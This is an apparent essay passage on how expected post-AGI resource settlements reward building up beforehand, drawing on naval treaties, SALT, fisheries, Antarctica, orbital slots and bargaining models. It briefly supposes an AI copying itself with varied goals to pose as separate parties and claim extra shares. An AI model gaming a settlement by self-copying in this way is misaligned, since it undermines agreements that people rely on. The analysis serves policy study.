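This method gave the United States, Britain and Japan a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan's delegates at first insisted on a different count, which put the United States at 100, Britain at 147 and Japan at 70.5, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war. By that count, the United States had about 31 per cent of the three navies' combined strength. Its unfinished ships helped raise that share to 38 per cent under Hughes's ratio, entirely at Britain's expense.

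Congress approved those ships in 1916, in the middle of the war, so the United States had not started them to improve its terms. The decision to keep building is harder to interpret. Century Ireland's *America increases naval expenditure while calling for worldwide disarmament* describes how the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, called for a disarmament conference in December 1920 while American naval spending was rising. The following April, according to Papers Past's *Naval Policy*, the House of Representatives rejected by a large majority a proposal to withhold the money until Harding called a conference. Congressmen who expected talks had a reason to keep building, but those who simply wanted a strong navy would have voted the same way. By November 1921 the country had spent over $330 million on 15 unfinished ships that Hughes then offered to scrap.

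There is much clearer evidence that Britain ordered ships to bargain with them. The Admiralty had wanted a new class of battlecruisers, the G3, since 1920, but the Cabinet obstructed them for months and then suddenly approved them, according to Navy General Board, a naval history site. The government ordered four on 26 October 1921, 17 days before the conference, and suspended the orders on 18 November, according to the warship reference site Navypedia. Navy General Board says historians agree that the government placed the orders purely to have something to bargain with, and that the Treasury had no intention of paying for the ships. The American plan still counted them as 172,000 of the 583,375 tons that Britain would give up, or nearly 30 per cent.

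The orders cost Britain very little, and they didn't get it a larger share than the United States got. They are still good evidence that governments build up, at least on paper, for a settlement they expect.

Japan would probably have built the battleship *Mutsu* even without the conference. It had begun the ship in 1918, and in February 1921, before the United States had approached anyone about a conference, British ministers told Parliament that the ship would probably be complete by the middle of the year (Hansard, 1921). Hughes listed *Mutsu* as unfinished and due for scrapping, although Japan's navy had commissioned it 19 days before the conference. That timing seems suspicious, and the navy may have hurried the last few weeks of work.

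Japan refused to give up the ship, and the conference deadlocked. Keeping it would leave Japan with two battleships of the latest design, so the United States insisted on completing two more of its own. The British government later said that it then had to build two new ships to keep the agreed ratios (Hansard, 1922). The dispute added five battleships to Hughes's plan (Navy General Board). In return, all three countries scrapped additional older ships.

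Keeping *Mutsu* did not increase Japan's share. Japan kept 301,320 tons of capital ships and the United States 500,650, still a ratio of three to five, according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, the official report by New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922). Both rivals demanded compensation for Japan's extra ship, so all three fleets became more modern and their relative strength stayed about the same.

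At the Washington Conference, the ability to build more ships probably mattered at least as much as the ships themselves. Hughes knew that the United States could afford another naval race and that Britain realistically could not, so the United States would have fared much better without a deal than its existing fleet suggested. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of American strength. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, it accepted 60 per cent in exchange for limits on fortifying bases in the western Pacific, which Hughes was willing to grant because he expected Congress to refuse to fund the fortifications.

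### The ships that the treaty left out

The Washington Naval Treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and it did not limit destroyers or submarines. Countries could therefore keep building all three, and had a new reason to if the next conference also divided navies by existing strength. A 1922 press report in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes raised this possibility within months of the signing. It predicted another conference in about 1929 and listed 52 American, 33 French and 24 Italian vessels of unrestricted types under construction.

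The powers met in London in 1930 and set limits on the smaller ships. Japan got better terms there than it would have under Hughes's original plan, which had also covered those ships.

| Type of ship | Japan's limit as a share of the American limit, Hughes's plan (1921) | London treaty (1930) |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 60% | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 60% | 70% |
| Destroyers | 60% | 70% |
| Submarines | 60% | 100% |

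Japan had built many such ships in the meantime, while the United States had built fewer than it could afford. Japan's admirals planned to use submarines and cruisers to wear down an American fleet crossing the Pacific, and would have wanted them even if they had expected no second conference. Japan's better terms therefore do not show that it built the ships to gain bargaining power. Nakatani notes that naval officers who opposed the Washington limits began to challenge them openly in 1930. At the end of 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

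Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch, so the delegates at the Washington Naval Conference broadly knew what they were dividing. Compute grows faster and its use is harder to observe, so diplomats would have less time to agree on a count and more to argue about than the delegates, who disputed whether one ship was finished. A country that accepted a small share after AGI might also never get a chance to increase it, whereas Japan, which accepted 60 per cent of the American battleship tonnage in 1922, was able to rebuild its navy later.

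### Bargaining chips in the SALT talks

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969 and signed two agreements in May 1972. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against ballistic missiles. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers, counting those already under construction. It left the Soviet Union with 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054.

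The Soviet Union had been building launchers quickly since the mid-1960s to catch up with the United States, so the talks cannot explain most of its lead in launchers. American negotiators accepted that lead because U.S. forces were technically better. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, the United States had more warheads, more accurate delivery systems and MIRVs (sets of warheads that one missile can send to separate targets).

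President Nixon's government openly defended some weapons as bargaining chips, which it wanted partly so that it could trade them away. The main example was Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. The full plan had 12 sites, and the first phase would protect two missile fields. The Senate approved the first phase in 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie, and the government then argued that cutting it would weaken its negotiators' position.

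The United States traded away most of Safeguard, its missile defence system. The ABM Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, and a 1974 amendment reduced that to one. The United States finished a single site in North Dakota, which became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The House voted to close it the next day. Safeguard had helped as a bargaining chip to secure a limit on Soviet defences, but the United States spent billions of dollars on a system it used for only a few months.

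By contrast, neither agreement limited MIRVs, which the United States began to deploy in 1970, while the talks were under way. *Salt I*, an evaluation written several years later, lists the failure to ban them while a ban was still possible among the main shortcomings. The Soviet Union deployed its own from the mid-1970s. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, although the number of launchers barely changed.

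The talks did not cause the MIRV programme. American engineers had developed the weapon in the 1960s, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and the military wanted it regardless of the talks. But the agreements may have made other weapons more likely. According to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff would not approve the agreements unless the government went ahead with new weapons, including the Trident submarine and a submarine-launched cruise missile. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a paper on the Nixon administration and MIRVs, argues that the Interim Agreement spurred the arms race and led to a sizable build-up.

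Here the settlement led to a build-up in a different way. The new weapons were partly a concession to win support at home, and a government might make similar concessions to get its military or its AI companies to accept a post-AGI deal.

Kissinger also encouraged work on long-range cruise missiles as a bargaining chip for the next round of talks. The armed services grew attached to the missiles, which became one of the most contentious issues in that round. The United States still uses the Tomahawk, which came out of the programme. Safeguard was easier to trade because many scientists and senators doubted that it would work. A government that builds weapons to bargain with may be willing to give up only the less effective ones.

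Officials also have a reason to call any weapon a bargaining chip, because its critics then seem to be undermining the negotiators. An official who defends data centres by pointing to talks with China may have the same reason. The owner's later concessions are better evidence of its motive than what it said when asking for the money.

No higher power could enforce SALT, and the same would be true of a settlement over AI. Forethought compares arms control agreements such as SALT to a repeated game in which each side watches the other and can retaliate against small violations. Satellite images could show how many missile silos each side had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. A limit on data centres would have a similar gap, because developers could keep improving the models that ran inside them. Developers can also install better software on existing chips much faster than engineers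 could fit new warheads to missiles.

### Fishing for a catch record

Fisheries provide far more cases than naval treaties do. When a government limits only the total catch, each crew tries to take as much as it can before the fleet reaches the limit. *Slowing the race to fish* explains that such a limit does not remove the incentive to race and can make the racing worse. By the early 1990s, the Alaskan halibut season had shrunk to a few openings a year, many lasting only 24 hours.

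One remedy is to give each boat a share of the total catch, often called a catch share. *Catch shares slow the race to fish* compared each of 39 American fisheries that adopted shares with a similar fishery that had none, before and after the change, and found that the shares slowed the race. In Alaska, the halibut season lengthened to about eight months after the government introduced shares in 1995. A cap on total AI compute without assigned shares might likewise encourage developers to grab what they could, whereas agreed shares would remove that particular reason to hurry.

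Most fisheries that divide the catch into shares have based the first shares at least partly on past catches. Only about 7 per cent used an equal split, sometimes combined with other rules. Skippers who expect shares to depend on past catches have a reason to fish harder before the division.

The incentive to build up a claim before a settlement can be large. Suppose that a boat's permanent annual quota will equal its average catch over three qualifying years. One extra tonne landed in one of those years adds a third of a tonne to the quota every year, or nearly 7 tonnes over 20 years, so the skipper could profit even if catching that extra tonne loses money. If every boat does this, the shares hardly change and the fish stock suffers. The longer a settlement lasts, the more it is worth spending beforehand to gain a larger share, which is worrying if a post-AGI division is meant to be permanent.

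Researchers have measured what happens after an allotment better than what happens before one. One informative example of the period before an allotment involves governments, which makes it closer to the case of AI. Iceland caught about 4,000 tonnes of mackerel in 2006 and nearly 160,000 in 2011, while the countries that fished the north-east Atlantic stock were arguing over how to divide it. The Faroe Islands, whose share of the agreed total had been around 5 per cent, set themselves a quota of 85,000 tonnes for 2010 and 150,000 for 2011. They got 12.6 per cent in a 2014 deal with the European Union and Norway. Iceland had increased its catch even more but stayed outside the deal.

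This growth had other causes besides the expected division. Mackerel had moved north-west in large numbers, and they were valuable, so Icelandic and Faroese boats would have caught them even without negotiations. Their arrival also gave both countries a separate argument for a larger share, that the stock now fed in their waters. The dispute probably made both countries less willing to limit their catches, but we cannot tell from the catch figures by how much.

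Fishery managers can guard against a last-minute rush by counting only catches from years that have already passed. When the council that manages Alaskan halibut voted for individual quotas in December 1991, it based them on catches from 1984 to 1990, so nobody could improve their record after the vote. Hughes achieved something similar by keeping his naval plan secret until he announced it. In both cases, people could still guess beforehand that past holdings would matter, as the British government did when it ordered the G3s.

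Basing the shares on capacity at a past date would also stop new data centres from counting towards them, provided that the parties kept to that date. Fishing boats have to keep to a cut-off date because a coastguard can seize their catch. The countries fishing for mackerel had no such authority above them, and they kept setting quotas that added up to more than scientists advised.

### Antarctica

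The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 was meant to keep countries' activity in Antarctica from affecting who owned it. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. Under Article IV, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no country can make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The article leaves existing claims as they were, so it postpones the division of Antarctica.

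Countries had been building up their claims in Antarctica for years before this. During the Second World War, Britain sent a secret expedition to set up permanent bases in territory it disputed with Argentina and Chile. Both countries then set up bases of their own, and in 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of British men landing at Hope Bay. The United States sent 13 ships and about 4,700 men in 1946, with orders that included strengthening a possible American claim. These expeditions were also useful for military training, exploration and prestige, but the post offices that countries kept there seem to have had no purpose except to support a claim.

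The 12 countries working in Antarctica first tried the rule informally during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme in 1957 and 1958. They agreed beforehand that their research would not affect anyone's territorial claim, then built dozens of stations. The United States put one at the South Pole, where most of the claims meet, and the Soviet Union put several in the part claimed by Australia. Claimants could tolerate this because the newcomers would gain no title from it. Removing the territorial reward did not reduce building overall, but it made the building much less likely to cause a fight.

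Some efforts to strengthen territorial claims in Antarctica have continued under the Antarctic Treaty. Argentina moved families to its Esperanza base, where the first known birth on the continent took place in 1978. Under Article IV the birth has no legal effect on Argentina's claim, but it might help Argentina if the treaty ever ended.

The Antarctic Treaty gives countries that joined after the original signatories a vote only while they carry out substantial research in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station. That vote became more valuable in 1982, when the voting members began to negotiate rules for mining. Their number grew from 14 at the start of the negotiations to 20 when they adopted a mining agreement in 1988. China opened its first station in February 1985 and received its vote that October. India and Brazil had received theirs two years earlier. All three had scientific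 reasons to go, and prestige mattered too, but the timing suggests that they also wanted to take part in the negotiations. The mining agreement never took effect, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead.

Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, a country could not use a new station to support a territorial claim, but under Article IX a station could help it qualify for a vote. A post-AGI settlement that fixed everyone's share of resources could similarly leave countries a reason to build more compute if those with more of it got more votes on how to interpret the settlement.

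Antarctica was an easy place to try such a rule. In 1959 nobody could make much money there, and any voting member can inspect any other's station. More importantly, a station gives its owner almost no power to take the rest of the continent, whereas a large stock of compute might let its owner take a great deal, whatever legal weight the parties had agreed to give it. Article IV is a better model for Moon bases than for compute, because a base's main value today may be to support a later claim.

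### Reserved places in orbit

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot. Satellites there that use the same radio frequencies must be spaced apart, which limits the number of useful positions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, manages the frequencies and positions under two very different rules.

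For most commercial satellites, whoever files first for a position in geostationary orbit gets priority. By the 1970s a few rich countries and the international operator Intelsat were using much of the orbit, and poorer countries feared that nothing would be left when they could afford satellites. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the stretches of orbit above their territory. After conferences in 1985 and 1988, members of the International Telecommunication Union adopted a plan for certain frequencies. It reserves at least one position for every country, on the same terms whether or not the country has satellites or rockets, with 800 megahertz of bandwidth to serve its own territory.

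Launching more satellites before 1988 would not have increased a country's reservation, so the plan gave nobody a reason to launch early. Under the first-come rule, by contrast, countries and companies have filed for many positions they could not immediately use. Tonga, with about 100,000 people, applied for 16 positions between 1988 and 1990. It kept six after other users objected, and leased them out. The practice has spread to lower orbits, where Rwanda filed in 2021 for more than 300,000 satellites.

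Of the five cases, this is the closest to a controlled comparison, because the same agency runs both systems for the same countries. The comparison is imperfect because operators were less interested in the plan's frequencies to begin with, which would have reduced the rush for them under any rule. That lower demand also explains why the countries that were ahead could accept equal treatment, since they kept nearly everything they were already using.

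The reservations have also proved less secure than they look. Many countries never used theirs, and the plan lets operators apply for additional systems in the same frequencies. Some of these additions left little protection for the unused positions, and in 2019 the ITU's members created special procedures to help the affected countries, most of them poorer ones, regain usable positions. A country that cannot launch a satellite depends on others to respect its place. Interference between satellites harms both operators, so even the strongest country has a reason to follow the plan. But no similar mutual harm would automatically protect a weak country's share of the resources after AGI.

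## Rules of division that reward strength less

The satellite plan of 1988 reserved a place in orbit for every country, including those without rockets. Powers dividing something more valuable may insist that strength count for something, but they could still choose a rule that rewards it less. Economists have compared several rules of division by calculating how many weapons the parties would build beforehand under each one.

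### Guns and disputed land

In the model of Anbarci and colleagues, two sides make guns and then divide a piece of disputed land by a rule that both knew in advance. The rules they study depend on two quantities. A side's war value is the harvest it could expect, on average, from fighting over the land with the guns that both sides have. Its ideal is the harvest it would get if its rival accepted the smallest share of land that the rival would still prefer to a war. They compare three rules:

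- Splitting the surplus gives both sides the same gain over their war values.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which two economists of those names proposed in 1975, moves both sides the same fraction of the way from war value to ideal.
- Equal sacrifice leaves both sides short of their ideals by the same amount.

Suppose the land covers 100 acres, the winner of a war takes all of it, and a side's harvest is the square root of its acreage, so each extra acre adds less than the one before. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, its war value is 6 (60 per cent of the 10 that all the land yields) and B's is 4. B would accept 16 acres, which yield 4, to avoid a war, so A's ideal is the harvest from the other 84, about 9.2. A would accept 36 acres, which yield 6, so B's ideal is the harvest from the other 64, which is 8.

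| A's chance of winning | Splitting the surplus | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50-50 | 50-50 | 50-50 |
| 60% | 64-36 | 61-39 | 58-42 |
| 80% | 88-12 | 82-18 | 76-24 |

Strength helps A under every rule, but it helps least under equal sacrifice. Raising A's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent shifts each side's war value by 1, but A's ideal rises by only about 0.5 and B's falls by only about 0.7. The ideals shift less because a side at its ideal already holds most of the land, so a few more acres would add little to its harvest. Equal sacrifice uses only the ideals, so the war affects the shares indirectly. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses both the ideals and the war values, and falls in between.

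Anbarci and colleagues prove that two sides with equal resources make the most guns when they expect to split the surplus, fewer under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each side ends up with half the land under all three rules, so the guns win neither side any extra land and only take workers away from farming. Both sides are therefore best off under equal sacrifice and worst off when they split the surplus.

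The size of the effect depends on the details. Suppose that neither side has any other land, that a side's harvest is the square root of its acres multiplied by its farm workers, and that its chance of winning equals its share of the guns. The model then gives these results:

| What the sides expect | Workers making guns | Harvest compared with having no guns |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50% | 50% |
| Splitting the surplus | 45% | 74% |
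| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 35% | 81% |
| Equal sacrifice | 27% | 86% |

The rules also differ in who bears the loss when one side moves workers from farming to making guns. When the sides split the surplus, the move reduces the amount they have to share, so the rival bears part of the loss, while only the side that armed gains a stronger claim. Under equal sacrifice, the move lowers that side's own ideal, which counts against it when the two sides work out the shares.

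The guns can stand for other costly preparations, such as lawyers or lobbyists. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) likewise treats arming and spending on lawsuits as ways to change what each side would get without a deal.

Anbarci and colleagues think this may give a purpose to the familiar hypocrisy of governments that condemn threats while continuing to arm. If the condemnations sustain a norm that threats should count for little, everyone may arm somewhat less. The model cannot show that condemnations have this effect, because it assumes that both sides follow the rule.

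### What equal sacrifice cannot do

Equal sacrifice reduces the build-up but does not end it. In the example, more than a quarter of the workers still make guns, and a side whose chance of winning rises to 80 per cent still gets three quarters of the land.

Its advantage also disappears if each additional acre is worth as much as the last. In the earlier example of 100 units, where war was worth 40 units to A and 20 to B, all three rules give 60-40. A government or an AI that valued each new star system as much as the last would have the same reason to arm under all three.

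If the first few units matter far more than the rest, equal sacrifice can give strength almost no weight. In Forethought's example of two powers dividing 10,000 units, each tenfold increase in holdings is equally valuable. Under equal sacrifice, a power with a 60 per cent chance of winning would get 51 per cent of the units, and one with a 90 per cent chance would get 62 per cent. Splitting the surplus would give the power with a 60 per cent chance 86 per cent of the units, and the one with a 90 per cent chance over 99.9 per cent.

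Those figures measure the surplus by how much each power values its holdings. The earlier calculation halved the surplus in plain units and gave the power with 60 per cent odds only 51 per cent. Two governments could therefore agree to "split the surplus" and still disagree over who gets a third of the universe.

Equal sacrifice has a similar difficulty, because it compares one side's loss with the other's. Nobody can measure how much a government minds getting fewer galaxies, and a side could get a larger share by convincing everyone that it minded more. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule avoids this problem because it compares only what fraction of its largest possible gain each side receives. That is a reason to consider the rule even though it leads to more guns.

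The proof covers only equal sides. In earlier numerical work, the same economists found that equal sacrifice was usually still best for both sides unless they were very different or cared little about the disputed land. In those cases, the two sides might prefer different rules. Neither of the other two rules was ever best for both.

The sides must also know the rule before they make their guns. If they chose it afterwards, the better-armed side would have a reason to insist on splitting the surplus, and both would expect this while arming. They must have the same rule in mind, too. If A, with its 60 per cent chance, expects to split the surplus and B expects equal sacrifice, they will claim 64 and 42 acres, more land than there is. Stastny and colleagues saw the same kind of mismatch among their AI agents.

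### Trade can make guns pointless

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, add trade to the problem. Two equal countries each spend part of a resource, such as oil or water, on guns. The rest forms a common pool, which they either fight over or divide. Each country can turn its share of the pool into a product that the other cannot make, and people want both products. War ends trade, so the winner gets the whole pool but only one of the products.

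Taking the whole pool leaves the winner without a trading partner. That loss is small if the two sides' products are much alike, but if they are very different, half the pool with a trading partner can be worth more than the whole pool without one.

Besides splitting the surplus and equal sacrifice, Garfinkel and Syropoulos consider Nash bargaining, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their war values. Their model implies the following spending on guns, as a share of each country's resource:

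| Half the pool with trade is worth | War | Splitting the surplus | Nash bargaining | Equal sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% of the whole pool without trade | 50% | 41% | 37% | 31% |
| 119% | 50% | 30% or none | 14% | None |
| 800% | 50% | 6% | 0.3% | None |

Under equal sacrifice, countries do not arm at all once half the pool with trade is worth at least as much as the whole pool without it. Each country's ideal division then leaves its rival with more than the rival would accept to avoid a war, because an impoverished rival would have little to trade. These ideals no longer depend on how a war would go, so arming cannot change the shares, even though the definition of equal sacrifice does not rule out threats.

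Splitting the surplus can also keep the peace without guns when the gains from trade are fairly large. If neither country is armed, one that made a few guns would get nearly the whole pool but lose most of its trade, so it prefers to stay unarmed. If its rival is already armed, it wants guns too, which is why the table gives two possible results. Governments that can talk to each other would presumably choose the unarmed result, since both do better.

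When the gains from trade are very large, splitting the surplus leads countries to arm a little again. Even an unarmed rival then gets a substantial share, so a country can make a few guns and claim more without destroying its trade. Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, though the amount may be tiny.

Whether trade would have this effect after AGI depends on how much the powers still needed each other. A country whose robots could make everything at home would be closer to the first row of the table, where every rule leads to a substantial build-up. Powers with different goals, like Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack AIs, might still gain from trade.

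Large differences in size can also make countries disagree about which rule to use. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that a much smaller country still prefers equal sacrifice, while the larger one may prefer to split the surplus. In their model, the countries bargain only once. If they had to divide the resource again later and could not commit to future shares, a country might fight now to avoid arming against the same rival indefinitely.

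### Rules that leave war out

The parties could also base the shares on something other than war. Suppose that A has 300 million people and B has 900 million, and that they will divide 100 units of resources in space. A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today and an 80 per cent chance by the time of the talks. Each side would lose 20 units by fighting. If each settled space alone, without interference from the other, A would end up with 55 units and B with 25. By cooperating, they could gain another 20 between them.

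| Basis of the shares | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength at the time of the talks, with the surplus halved | 80 | 20 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |
| Population | 25 | 75 |
| Strength as it is today, with the surplus halved | 60 | 40 |
| What each would have if left alone, plus half the gain from cooperating | 65 | 35 |

None of the last four rules would give A a larger share for building missiles between now and the talks, though by then A might do better in a war than with the equal or population-based shares. But each rule gives A and B something else to compete over.

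### Equal shares and the number of parties

Equal shares can be easier to uphold than unequal ones. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) imagines two partners making something worth a dollar. Before they finish, either could steal it and sell it for 60 cents. If they have agreed to split the dollar evenly, a 10-cent penalty for stealing is enough to deter both. If they have agreed on 70-30, the partner who expects 30 cents would steal unless the penalty were at least 30 cents. Heavier penalties presumably take more resources to enforce, so the even split takes the fewest to maintain.

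This result depends on the kind of penalty. Tatur finds that the Kalai-Smorodinsky division would be the easiest to maintain if thieves instead faced a fixed chance of being caught and losing everything. The result also depends on the partners being equally able to steal. If one could get 80 cents for the unfinished product and the other only 40, a 10-cent penalty would support only a 70-30 split. Equal shares would need a 30-cent penalty, so strength could again affect the terms by making equal shares harder to enforce.

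Equal shares also reward splitting up. If B became two countries, there would be three parties, and B's two halves would together receive 67 units instead of 50. A could respond by granting some of its provinces independence on paper. The proportional gain is larger when there are more parties. If one of ten parties split in two, its combined share would rise from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent.

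Countries rarely divide themselves to gain extra shares, but a company can set up subsidiaries in days. An AI could copy itself and give each copy slightly different goals so that the copies counted as separate parties. The rule would also discourage useful mergers. If several bridge powers combined their AI programmes and the others then treated them as one party, they would lose most of their shares.

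The parties could prevent this by agreeing on a closed list at the start. Everyone would then lobby to be on the list, and large powers would sponsor small allies they could rely on to share their winnings.

### Counting people

Allocating shares by population gives nobody a reason to form new countries, because splitting a population doesn't change its total. These shares also seem hard to manipulate quickly, since even if a country's birth rate doubled, its share would change only slightly before the talks.

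Taking people from a rival would be faster. If A annexed a region of B with 100 million inhabitants, its share would rise from 25 units to 33. A rule meant to make strength irrelevant could therefore reward conquest, unless the parties used an old census or gave each person's share directly to that person. If people received their shares directly, a government could still tax those it had conquered, but its gain would be smaller and less certain. Governments might also compete for immigrants, which would be a much less harmful way to increase their shares.

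The biggest problem is deciding who counts as a person. If the parties counted AIs and A ran 2.4 billion of them, A's share would rise from 25 per cent to 75. Anyone with enough chips could create more AIs, so the population rule would reward compute almost directly. Counting only humans would remove that incentive but give AIs nothing of their own, which could be a serious injustice if they have interests that matter morally.

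### Freezing the shares at a past date

A freeze removes the reward for further building only if the parties choose a date that has already passed, as the halibut managers did.

Until A and B choose a date, A has a reason to stall. Its chance of winning will rise from 60 to 80 per cent by the time of the talks, so using that later date instead of today's would gain it 20 units. B would want an earlier date, perhaps one before A's latest data centres opened. If neither knows which year will count, both have a reason to keep building every year.

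The parties would also have to agree on what to measure. A would favour chips if it had most of them, and B might favour factories. Each would search its records for capacity it could claim to have owned on the chosen date. A side that had hidden some of its compute would have to reveal it or lose credit for it. Forging records could be extremely profitable, since they would determine each side's share for a very long time.

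Governments might also build more in areas the freeze did not cover, as they did after the Washington Naval Treaty, in case the next settlement rewarded past holdings too.

### What each side would have if left alone

The last rule still splits a surplus, but its fallback is a peaceful alternative instead of war. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, shows why the choice of fallback matters. It criticises the CoCo value, a rule whose fallback is a contest where each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus its rival's. Under this rule, the sides split what they gain by avoiding that contest.

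Suppose A invents a weapon that it doesn't want to use, but that B would pay $1,000 to avoid. The weapon lowers B's fallback by $1,000, so splitting the surplus equally gives A an extra $500. This rule gives everyone a reason to invent worse ways of hurting each other, even if nobody ever uses them.

Diffractor suggests a fallback in which each side does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing. If talks failed, A would gain nothing by using its weapon, so the weapon should not affect the terms. But a country that could profit from seizing its neighbour's mines would still seize them in this fallback. The proposal therefore removes the reward for pure threats of destruction but leaves much of the reward for being able to take things. A baseline in which neither side interferes with the other would remove both rewards.

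Diffractor admits the proposal is incomplete, because there may be many fallbacks in which each side is doing the best it can, with no principled way to choose between them. With more than two parties, the result also depends on whether the parties outside a coalition cooperate or fight each other. A commenter on the post notes that parties might change their own preferences before bargaining. For example, a developer could train its AI to enjoy using the weapon, which would make the threat part of the fallback again.

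A non-interference baseline has a different weakness: nobody can observe how much of space A and B would each have settled without interference, so the two would argue about it. If A's experts convinced a referee that A would have reached 65 units by itself instead of 55, the gain from cooperating would shrink to 10 units and A would receive 70 units instead of 65. A side therefore gains half a unit for every unit of exaggeration that the referee believes.

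A and B would also dispute what counts as interference. Suppose B would reach only 15 units without A's chips. If refusing to sell B chips counts as leaving it alone, A's share rises from 65 to 70. The same question arises if A occupies the best sites on the Moon first, or if B copies A's technology without permission.

A more serious problem with AI is that the same capacity can serve both war and peaceful growth. More missiles would not increase what A could achieve if left alone, but more compute, robots and rockets would. If A could raise its peaceful result from 55 to 65 by building data centres faster, it would gain 5 units, the same as if it had exaggerated. A settlement that gave no weight to what A might seize or destroy could therefore still reward A for racing to superintelligence.

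The parties could instead base the division on a forecast of what each side would achieve with the capacity it has today. Building new data centres would then not increase a side's share, but the parties would again have to agree on a date and a way to measure capacity, as well as on the forecast.

### Mixing the rules

Combining several rules would reduce the gain from each kind of manipulation. If A and B averaged the equal, population-based and frozen shares, A would get 45 units and B 55. B would then gain about 6 units instead of 17 by splitting into two countries, and A would gain about 17 instead of 50 from counting 2.4 billion AIs as people. But the incentives would remain, and the negotiators could dispute three sets of definitions.

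If the list of parties, the census and the measure of strength all came from the same past date, nothing that anyone founded, annexed or built later could increase their share.

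## Whether the stronger side would agree now

A side that is ahead gives something up when it accepts a division that ignores its lead. This problem arises in Plan A, the scenario that AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China open their AI data centres to each other's inspectors and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the team worked hard to give China believable reasons to sign. One was that China was losing the race and would gain from an "enforced tie". For America, the scenario simply assumes a wise and far-sighted government.

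Forethought gives the leader a selfish reason to sign, which is that it might still lose.

### What a leader should accept while it could still lose

In Forethought's example, the winner of a race between two powers gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. Utility is the base-10 logarithm of units, so a side with probability *p* of winning expects a utility of 4*p*. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, for a utility of about 3.7. A side should therefore prefer the split unless its chance of winning is above about 92 per cent. The same applies to its rival, so both should prefer an even split if each side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent.

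The table gives the least that each side would accept instead of racing, and the surplus left over.

| Leader's odds | Least the leader would accept | Least the follower would accept | Surplus, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 84% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 9% |

A leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning would refuse a half share but accept two thirds. Some deal remains possible until one side is certain to win, though the terms become more lopsided as that side's odds improve.

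### The cost of waiting and the payment to the leader

Forethought also argues that both sides should sign as early as they can. If both reason well from the same information, the odds they assign today must equal the average of the odds they expect to assign tomorrow. A leader that expected its odds to rise would already have raised its estimate.

Suppose the leader's odds are 80 per cent today and will be either 95 or 65 per cent next year, with equal probability. The surplus is 84 per cent of the total today. Next year it will be 37 per cent if the leader's odds rise and 96 per cent if they fall, an average of about 66 per cent. A rise in the leader's odds shrinks the surplus by much more than an equal fall enlarges it. Forethought proves that the expected surplus falls with delay whatever the starting odds.

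The leader may still want to wait. If the two sides split the surplus equally whenever they sign, the leader would get 5,789 units by signing today. By signing next year it would get either 8,154 or 5,186, and it values that gamble as much as a guaranteed 6,503. The follower would get 4,211 today and values waiting at only 2,981.

The follower can solve this by offering the leader 6,503 units now. The follower would keep 3,497, which is still better for it than waiting. The transfer comes out of the value that a delay would have destroyed.

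But the example also shows that the 92 per cent limit is incomplete, because it compares an even split only with a race to the finish. The leader here, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, would much rather have 5,000 units than race, but it would refuse them because it expects a better offer next year. The follower could announce that it will never offer more than half, but the leader has little reason to believe this, because the follower would gladly take 1,846 units if its odds fell to 5 per cent. Its alternative to a deal would then be worth less than 2 units.

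### Weaker aversion to risk

The wide range of acceptable odds depends on how strongly both powers dislike risk. The table shows the same calculation for a square-root scale, on which extra resources lose value more slowly, and for a side that values resources in proportion to their amount. It also includes a smaller deal, in which each side keeps 1,000 units whoever wins and the winner takes the other 8,000.

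| How both sides value resources | Odds at which both accept an even split | Surplus at even odds | Odds at which both accept a guaranteed tenth each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 8–92% | 98% | 1.5–98.5% |
| Square root | 30–70% | 49% | 14–86% |
| In proportion | 50% only | None | 50% only |

A government that mainly wants security and prosperity for its people may be close to the first row, since a few star systems would provide both. A leader or an AI that wants to fill the universe with something could be in the last row, and would then demand 60 per cent of the total once its odds reached 60 per cent.

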